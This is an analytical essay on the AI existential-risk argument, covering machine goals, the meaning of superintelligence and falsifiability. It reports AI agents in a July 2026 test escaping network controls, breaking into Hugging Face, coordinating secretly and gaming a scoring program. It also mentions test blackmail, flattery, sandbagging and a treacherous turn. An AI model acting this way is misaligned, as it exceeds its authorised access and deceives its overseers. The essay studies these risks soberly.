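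A better, related argument is that evolution favoured animals that competed for food, mates and safety, whereas software didn't develop under those pressures, so we have no particular reason to expect a machine to share an animal's drive to dominate. This is a sensible answer to anyone who imagines a machine with a grudge. But the risk argument doesn't rely on an inherited drive, because in its fourth premise the reason to avoid shutdown comes from the task. Training also resembles selection in that engineers keep adjusting a model towards whatever behaviour scores well. We don't know whether this could produce something like a drive to survive. Experiments could help to answer that, so it can't be a category error to ask.

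The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen uses mental words for AI when they suit him. A few pages before he compares AI to a toaster, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". If he means only that the tutor will behave as a compassionate person would, then he has accepted a sense of "compassionate" that doesn't require the tutor to be alive, and a machine could be ruthless in the same sense.

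Ryle's story also counts against Andreessen, who looks over the machine, finds mathematics and code, and concludes that it has no goals, much as the visitor looked over the colleges and found no university. If wanting is a matter of how a system's parts work together, a list of the parts can't show that the system wants nothing. Ryle was writing about people, and he might not have extended his view to computers. Someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling will reject the comparison, but that is a disputed theory of the mind. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a state is a desire because of the part it plays in producing behaviour. On that view, a machine could in principle have desires.

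### Does a chess program want to win?

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goals that does not depend on what a thing is made of. From the early 1970s he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can take the physical stance and calculate from the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. We can also take the intentional stance, where we work out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what its goals are, then expect it to do whatever would achieve those goals.

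Dennett used a chess computer as an example. Players can't track the currents in its circuits, and few could follow its code, but if they assume it wants to win, they can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system in this way, it really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

John Searle objected that such a system only behaves as if it wanted something. Water also runs downhill as if it wanted to reach the bottom, so if behaving this way were enough to have goals, almost everything would have them.

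Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this question in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a rock rolling down a hill wants nothing, but they would start to call an object's behaviour "wantlike" if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down. A thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit has a little of this quality, but not much, because if its thermometer sticks at 67 it will run the heater for ever without detecting the fault.

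They then discuss the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. During the inspection, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and by his account she did this forty times. In another colony, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. This second wasp seems to have been pursuing a goal, rather than following a fixed routine like the first. Fabre could see that difference without knowing what either wasp felt.

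This makes wanting a matter of degree and gives us a way to test for it. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define an AI as wanting something if it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether it has feelings.

The book applies this test to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish passes easily on the board, because the game will end the same way almost whatever its opponent tries. Andreessen might reply that the goal belongs to the programmers. Yudkowsky and Soares address this objection in their remarks on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, not its engineers, searched through the chess positions, and it wasn't pursuing the fame and promotion that the engineers wanted.

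But Stockfish also shows how little this kind of wanting may involve. If someone switches off the computer in the middle of a winning game, Stockfish does nothing to prevent it, because it only compares chess moves. So a system can steer far better than any person in one domain and have no tendency to protect itself outside it. Stockfish is a good counterexample to the claim that only living things can steer towards an outcome, but it doesn't support the fourth premise, which requires a system that can take account of its own situation in the world and act on it.

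### Does it matter whether the wanting is real?

Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether Stockfish "really" wants to win: "That's between you and your dictionary." An essayist in the online magazine The Hinternet accuses them of something close to a motte-and-bailey retreat, in which a writer makes a bold claim and falls back on a modest one under attack. Here the bold claim is that AI systems will probably form malign intentions, and the modest one is that it makes no difference whether they have intentions at all. The essayist argues that much of their book makes sense only if machines wake up, and that whether an AI is conscious, or wants anything, "matters predictively".

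This objection is more serious than Andreessen's and incompatible with it. If real wanting would change what a machine does, then the claim that a machine wants something is meaningful, and we can look for signs that it does.

One can support the essayist's view by comparing a language model to an actor playing Macbeth. The actor doesn't want the crown, and he puts the dagger down when the play ends, but someone who had seen only the play might predict that he would kill to become king. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing by people who had goals, so what looks like ambition in a model may be a performance that ends when the setting changes. Anyone who predicts a takeover from a few alarming transcripts may be making the same mistake.

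But we know from what the actor does after the play that he isn't ambitious. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers this, since it requires steering that persists when circumstances change. If two machines would act alike in every situation, learning that only one of them feels anything can't improve our predictions. If they would act differently in some situation, the definition can take account of that difference in behaviour.

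The essayist still has a point, because nobody observes a machine in every situation. We have to guess the rest of its behavior from a sample, and it helps to know how the machine works, such as whether it models its surroundings and compares possible actions by their results. Someone who knew that Fabre's first wasp was following a fixed routine could have predicted the forty-first inspection. Consciousness would matter for prediction only if this kind of planning depended on it. Chess programs compare millions of positions, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Anyone who says that some more general kind of planning requires consciousness should explain where the requirement begins and why.

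The complaint about a retreat is fair when a careless writer defines wanting as steering and then starts talking about resentment or cruelty. But the six premises don't mention either, and the paper clip maximiser has no malice.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best public case for testing these ideas. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, several of the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The models were working under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

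Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that work on a task with software tools) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it.

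These events are hard to describe without using words for goals. The agents ran into obstacles, looked for ways around them and shared what they found. By Yudkowsky and Soares' definition, many of them wanted something, at least during the test. OpenAI had not intended them to pursue it this way. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

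Accounts of the agents' aims have differed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the effort seemed to go into understanding how the scorer worked. If it made no sense to ascribe aims to a machine, neither account could be more accurate than the other. But the investigators could compare both with what the agents wrote and did, and anyone designing the next test would want to know which is right.

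We learn much less from the incident about wanting in the Hinternet essayist's sense. OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the problem they had been set. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but Carreira's employer was the victim. Neither remark settles whether the agents had subjective experience, but we can say that they broke in without knowing that.

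It gives modest support to the fourth premise. The agents gained access and information because these were useful for something else, as instrumental convergence predicts. But people had set them a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task. About 500 of the 1,200 agents also did not join in, so we should be wary of general claims about what the agents wanted.

The incident is very weak evidence about extinction. These agents broke into a company, which falls far short of defeating every attempt to stop them, and people did find out and stop them. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, but if it is right, the same behaviour would have been harder to continue outside a test.

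OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week from 7 to 13 July, although by its own account the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question matters most for the risk argument. It is about behaviour, and researchers can study it by changing the circumstances and watching what the agent does.

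### Dangers that need no goals

If Andreessen is right that no machine can ever have a goal, the first two premises of the risk argument would be unaffected, because a program could do AI research, and speed it up, without wanting anything. The premises that mention goals would fail as worded, but a defender could restate them in terms of what a system steers towards. A system that keeps steering towards disaster while people try to stop it is just as dangerous if we call its behaviour a malfunction.

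Misuse and accidents would still be possible too. Andreessen himself lists people doing bad things with AI as a risk separate from AI deciding to kill.

Software has already caused a large accident without having any goal of its own. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far more aggressively than he had planned and slowed thousands of machines until they were almost useless. The smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, has no goals either, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

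Something isn't safe just because it isn't alive. To argue that AI is safe, Andreessen has to rely on his other claim, that people control it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which did not control them for several days.

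## Does "more intelligent than humans" mean anything definite?

A critic can accept that machines might have goals and still object to the word "superintelligence". People and machines are each good at some mental tasks and bad at others, so it may be a confusion to rank them on a single scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further. In a list of claims reproduced by The New Atlantis, he says that intelligence is not a single dimension, and therefore that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". If he is right, the second premise of the risk argument, that AI will go far beyond human ability, is meaningless, and so is the sixth, about what such a system could do to us.

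### Pinker's objection and Alexander's reply

Steven Pinker makes a more careful version of the objection. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and replied six days later with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He complained that people who expect disaster treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

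The point about experiment is sound. Nobody can deduce whether a new drug prevents strokes over ten years, however clever they are. But people work under the same limit, so it gives no reason to think that machines will stop at the human level. The risk argument requires only a system that is more capable than the people trying to stop it, not an omniscient one.

In his reply, Alexander said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He thought his case needed no more philosophy than that. He also reviewed Pinker's record. In a 2022 letter (*Will future deep learning models with more parameters*), Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. The following year, in an interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and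 AGI Feb 2023*, Pinker said we would probably always have devices that "exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". GPT-4 then solved the simple sums that GPT-3 had got wrong.

Pinker has conceded part of this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026) that he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in the 2022 exchange and published some of it on his blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he wrote that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while his own was more impressed by what it could do.

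A bad forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster's next one less, but it doesn't count against Pinker's objection to a single scale of intelligence, which isn't a forecast. Models could improve at every task anyone tries even if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities. Alexander's series is also inconclusive, because numbers can rise for ever without passing a given level. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, and says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just below human ability. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us where progress will level off.

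The exchange continued in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) parodied both men in Rand's voice, asking Alexander "Smarter at what?" and giving Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir".

### Machines larger than people

Alexander's best answer to the conceptual objection is an April Fools' Day joke. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) gives seven arguments that machines could never be larger than humans. As Alexander retells the relevant one, size isn't a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, so it is naive to ask whether a machine could be "bigger" than a person.

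A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander argues that words like "big" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. We can be more exact, because the ship exceeds the person in length, width, height, volume and weight, and so is bigger however much each dimension counts. Kelly's inference therefore fails. Intelligence may well have many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" would still have a clear meaning for a machine that beat us on all of them.

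The joke exposes a bad argument, but it can't show that a machine more intelligent than humans is possible, whereas ships show that machines can be larger than humans. No machine will ever beat people at every conceivable task, because somebody can always invent one that rewards making the mistakes a person would make. We can only compare machines with people on every dimension once we have said which tasks matter.

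Existing AI systems are much harder to compare with us than a ship is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, predicts that AI will continue to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one field. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that this can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. Alexander agrees that abilities are uneven now, but expects a system that keeps improving to eventually pass us even at the things it does relatively badly. That follows only if its weak abilities don't stall below our level.

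Proponents of the risk argument can answer Robbins's question by naming the abilities its premises require. The first two premises are about AI research, and the sixth is about whatever it takes to defeat human opposition, which presumably includes planning, deception and breaking into computers. Once these abilities are named, the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". But proponents then have to show that the abilities will arrive together, which would be easy if intelligence were a single scale.

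### What a single factor is

In people, different mental abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He extracted a common factor, now called *g*, from these correlations, and later research has confirmed the pattern many times.

A small invented example shows how this works for AI. Four models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

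| Model | Translation | Trivia | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 85 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Suppose we know only each model's average score and the average score on each test. The average over the whole table is 50, and B's average is 10 points below that. The average for coding is 40, so we would predict that B scores 30 on coding. It actually scores 50, an error of 20. If we do this for all twelve scores, the squared errors add up to 1,500. If we had ignored the differences between models and predicted the average for each test, they would have added up to 7,500. Knowing one number for each model therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variation between models on the same test. A real factor analysis also works out how much weight to give each test, but the idea is the same.

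Although the single number explains 80 per cent of the variance, it predicts some results badly. B's average is twice A's, but B is worse at translation. C is well ahead of B overall but worse at coding. The factor fits trivia perfectly and the other two tests less well.

Alexander reports almost exactly this figure for real models. He credits Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, with finding that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". That phrase goes too far, since a percentage of this kind describes all the benchmarks pooled together, and the fit can be much worse on one of them, as it is for translation in the table. The paper covers about 100 publicly available models and treats their performance as depending on a "low-dimensional capability space",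 which means a few numbers, not necessarily one. Still, if abilities were as separate as Pinker suggests, a few numbers would explain far less of the variance.

Alexander also cites research on animals, and concludes that chimpanzees really are smarter than mice. Of the studies he mentions, those on rats compare individuals of one species, while Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared primate species by counting published reports of behaviour such as tool use. The best-known study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, from 2014, included birds but used only two tasks, both of which test self-control. These results make a general factor in animals plausible, but they provide very little evidence about whether animals and software belong on the same scale. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, suggested in an exchange with Pinker that years of arguing about *g* have primed people to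 see every species, and machines too, on a single scale.

### Why abilities might rise together and then part

A factor summarizes how scores vary within a group, and several different causes could produce the same summary. For example, height, vocabulary and running speed all increase with age in children between four and sixteen, so one factor would account for most of the differences among them. But being tall doesn't give a child a large vocabulary, and the pattern breaks down soon after sixteen, when people stop growing taller but keep learning words.

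Something similar may be true of AI models. Newer ones generally use more computing power and data, which would raise most scores at once. Alexander similarly thinks a model's intelligence depends on its size and training data, much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons. If so, the factor should keep rising as models grow, but only abilities that improve with more computing power and data would rise with it. An ability that depends on slow experiments, or on examples nobody has written down, could fall behind.

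*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, gives further reasons for caution. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that correlations like Spearman's can arise without any general ability, if separate skills help one another to develop. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 1997 that being able to rank things by an attribute doesn't show that the attribute is a quantity. On the Mohs scale, which ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. So "ten times as intelligent as Einstein" may have no meaning even if "more intelligent than Einstein" does.

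The third reason concerns the most ambitious attempt at a single measure. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for most. But the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of computer can reverse the ranking, until an agent that does nothing comes out close to the top. This rules out a uniquely correct number for intelligence in general. It doesn't touch a comparison on named tasks, and the risk argument can make do with that.

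### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scale that people now quote most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, then choosing the values that best fit the published scores. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it should get 88. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link them.

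Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The rise of about 41 points reflects higher scores on a wide range of tests, so Alexander is plainly right that "better" means something here. A critic who says the two models can't be meaningfully compared has to explain why the newer one scores higher on so many tests.

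The figures don't mean that the newer model is a third more intelligent. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it could have chosen any other pair of numbers. The steps on the scale are equal only if one accepts the curve in the formula. The method allows only one capability number per model, so the index can't be evidence that one number is enough. Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for a second pattern in the scores and found one, which he jokingly called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models tended to be strong on tasks that require acting with software tools and weaker on vision and mathematics.

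Nothing on the scale marks human level, either. Past scores can be used to estimate the index in 2028, but not which human abilities a model with that score will have passed, because this depends on tasks that the benchmarks may not include. A high score is even less informative about power in the world, because defeating human opposition also takes access, money, equipment and time, and depends on what the opposition does. Hanania has argued that the returns to intelligence diminish, so that each gain adds less influence than the last. He could be wrong, since an advantage in hacking might bring a great deal of influence, as Hugging Face's experience illustrates, but a benchmark average can't settle the question.

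### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will outgrow human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between premises, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

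Their example is a superintelligent machine that aims to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the argument expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to think of that couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can't, people do an important kind of thinking that it doesn't, so it isn't superintelligent in the general sense. If it can, we shouldn't assume it will keep its goal.

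Pinker had made a rougher version of the same complaint. In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a machine which pursued paper clips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid". This treats caring about several things as part of being intelligent. A defender can reply that a machine may know that people don't want to become paper clips but give that no weight in choosing what to do, and that calling it stupid wouldn't make it less capable.

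The mathematician Olle Häggström gave Müller and Cannon much the same reply. A machine can consider that some things matter more than Go, and may even reason well about ethics, without acting on those thoughts. It will judge a proposed change of goal by the goals it already has, and if its goal is to win at Go, giving up Go looks like a way to lose. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) also argues that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still have morally bad goals. Müller and Cannon could reply that anyone who fully understands what is good will pursue it, but that view is disputed, and the two senses of "intelligence" don't establish it.

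A simpler reply is to use the instrumental sense throughout. Doing AI research is a matter of finding means to an end, and so is getting past people who stand in the way. Neither obviously requires a system to ask whether its goal is worthwhile. The benchmarks in Epoch's index fit the instrumental sense well, because each measures how well a model does a task that someone else has set. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence.

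Defining intelligence as purely instrumental, meaning the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, fixes the argument's logic but weakens the evidence for it. Defenders often point out that humans came to dominate other animals through intelligence, but human intelligence was never purely instrumental. People argue about what to want, and they cooperate partly because they can change one another's minds about it. A machine that couldn't reconsider its goals might be worse at the things that gave humans their power, while one that could might revise them, particularly if training had left it with conflicting ones. Nobody knows whether that would be better or worse for us.

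## Can the claim be tested, or is it a matter of faith?

A claim can make sense even if nobody can test it. The number of dinosaurs alive at noon on a given day 70 million years ago was either odd or even, but nobody will ever find out which. Some critics think the argument for AI risk is untestable in the same way, and that people who are sure of something nobody can test must be taking it on faith.

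### What Popper asked for

The complaint usually goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans could prove it. Popper admired Einstein's general theory of relativity because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers at the eclipse of 1919 could have found the prediction wrong. He thought much less of Alfred Adler's psychology because it could use the same feeling of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

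Popper used falsifiability to separate science from non-science, but he didn't think that everything outside science was false. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes arguments for a high risk as unfalsifiable and short of evidence, but concedes that this doesn't make them wrong. Its author is optimistic about alignment and expects engineers to solve it by improving the technology step by step.

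Some claims that have nothing to do with AI also fail Popper's test. "This dam could burst" means only that a burst is possible, so no number of dry years contradicts it. A claim about probability is also compatible with any outcome. If a coin supposedly lands heads 10 per cent of the time and we get 60 heads in 100 throws, we can still reasonably reject the figure, and Popper allowed scientists to adopt rules for doing so. But humanity has only one future, so no outcome could refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent.

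A prediction that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 is falsifiable in the way Popper wanted, because anyone alive in 2031 could see that it had failed. Nobody could ever confirm it, though, because nobody would be alive if it came true. For the same reason, nobody could observe the only event that would refute Jensen Huang's "0 per cent chance".

The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed a more general difficulty in 1906. A hypothesis predicts nothing until we add other assumptions, so when a prediction fails we can blame one of those instead. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's theory of gravity.

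Both rescues were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because anyone with a telescope could check them. A defender of the risk argument may also add an assumption to explain awkward evidence, as long as someone can check it.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) applies a test like Popper's to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the answer. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by mentioning that their critics say its work will destroy the world.

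Barnett and colleagues first criticize the book's evidence. Its main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals spends some 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented company, but cites almost no experiments. They want a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

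*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by a forum user called S.K., answers Mechanize's essay almost paragraph by paragraph and names a testable prediction. Training should give a system goals that are easy to learn and usually earn reward, instead of the goals its makers intended. A model that scores well when users approve of it should therefore learn to flatter them. OpenAI's GPT-4o did learn to flatter users, contrary to the company's specification for its models.

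The prediction came true, but it wasn't very risky. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the Mechanize essay pointed out that engineers had seen this behaviour long before. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track collected its reward by driving back and forth along one straight stretch.

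A successful prediction favours a theory only over rivals that predicted something else. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against the view that AI would remain a passive tool, but barely against the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had already listed reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend) among the most plausible risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in their online supplement, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or drove users to delusion. They think it shows that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human. They argue, for example, that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was imitating a real person. S.K. replies that GPT-4o also developed an obsession with spirals, which few people share, and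 that Grok's outburst followed an ordinary instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

This dispute matters less than either side supposes. Another forum commenter observed that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Yudkowsky and Soares need the alien drives to support their near-certainty of disaster, but those drives don't appear in any of the six premises.

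The charge in the essay's title rests on a different observation, that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict that they would. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The Mechanize essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office, a story one could tell about anybody.

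The comparison is a good reply to people who treat a hidden motive as likely merely because it is possible, but it leaves out the training. If the office paid a bonus for every cookie, we would learn less about a colleague's generosity from a full plate, though we still wouldn't have any reason to suspect poison.

S.K. adds that no present model could survive without people or take over, so one that tried would gain nothing. This is an extra assumption of the kind Duhem described, and researchers can partly check it by finding out whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and whether it behaves differently when it has more access or believes nobody is watching. If models went on behaving well as their opportunities grew, and couldn't tell tests from real work, the theory should lose support. A defender who answered each such result by saying that the dangerous level of ability must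 be higher still would be like the astronomers who kept looking for the planet Vulcan to save Newton's theory.

Barnett and colleagues suspect that this has already happened. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them act friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had allowed for both. Yudkowsky usually replies that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can be sure that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. That is true, but the physics of heat also predicts that the water will cool as the ice melts, which anyone can check with a thermometer.

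### Evolution, upbringing and second chances

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love ice cream. They argue that training an AI will likewise produce goals that nobody chose. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts all of the network's parameters. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will almost certainly think so too.

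One forum reply is that engineers adjust all those parameters only through a scoring rule and a fixed method of updating, both simple enough to write into DNA, so being able to change every parameter doesn't mean they can choose the result. S.K. objects to the upbringing comparison on the grounds that societies which condemned sex outside marriage still had plenty of it, so people can learn a rule thoroughly and still break it. These analogies don't settle how closely a model's behaviour follows its training in unfamiliar conditions, but experiments on existing models can help.

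The book also claims that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure would kill them. Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp line between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that is strong enough. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily but not nearly powerful enough to conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which engineers can find and correct faults. They credit such corrections with making GPT-5 far more obedient than GPT-1.

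A forum commenter answered that early humans were smarter than other animals for a long time before a further gain in intelligence suddenly let them dominate. So a middle stage might end without much warning. More fundamentally, engineers can correct only the faults they discover, and a capable system might have a reason to hide some.

Two of the forum's commenters tried to negotiate a bet on their disagreement. One, a sceptic, was willing to stake up to $10,000 against early AGI or its supposed consequences. The other pointed out that money would be worthless to him after a catastrophe, so the sceptic would have to pay first and be repaid with interest if the world survived. The sceptic worked out that $1 invested in 2026 might grow to $1.92 by 2035. Since he saw a one-in-four chance that the other would never pay, he wanted at least $2.56 back for each dollar. Their negotiation shows that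 people can work out betting terms for this disagreement, even though only the sceptic could enjoy winning.

### The record up to 2025 and what happened next

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tested the argument more directly, by checking it against events from 2023 to 2025. He looked for an intelligence explosion, the superintelligence it should produce and lethal misalignment, and found no example of any of them. He reported that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two, that people had devised every major advance in design, and that the models showed no strategic awareness. The models also flattered their users, which he took to be the opposite of cold calculation.

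Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He calls a smooth curve of progress the "observed" record, but he calculated it by putting the growth in computing power into a formula that assumes smooth progress, so it couldn't have shown a sudden acceleration. He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending soared. Scores can't exceed 100, so gains were bound to shrink as the leading models neared the top.

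El Louadi is right that sixty years without an explosion should make us somewhat more sceptical, but how much more depends on how soon one was expected. Suppose someone thought an explosion had a 50 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it was going to happen, a 5 per cent chance of starting by 2025. Seeing no explosion by then would lower their probability that one will ever happen only to 48.7 per cent. The drop would be much larger for someone who had confidently expected an explosion by 2000.

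The finding about strategy has held up least well, because in July 2026 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face planned together for days, whether or not they were aware of anything. His claim that people control every stage of development is also weaker now that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, though under human supervision. Nobody has yet observed a model improving itself indefinitely without people, or an AI takeover, so those two findings stand. The argument is at least partly testable, since the results changed within a year.

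### When good behaviour proves little

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that testing an AI system in a sealed environment, and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough, could fail to show whether it was safe. A system with hostile goals might realise that it was being tested and behave perfectly until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The system might also fail hard tests on purpose to seem less capable than it was.

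John Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this warning to an argument in the philosophy of religion. William Rowe had described a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to tell whether God has a reason. In both cases, people defend a belief about a vastly superior mind by denying that we can judge from appearances.

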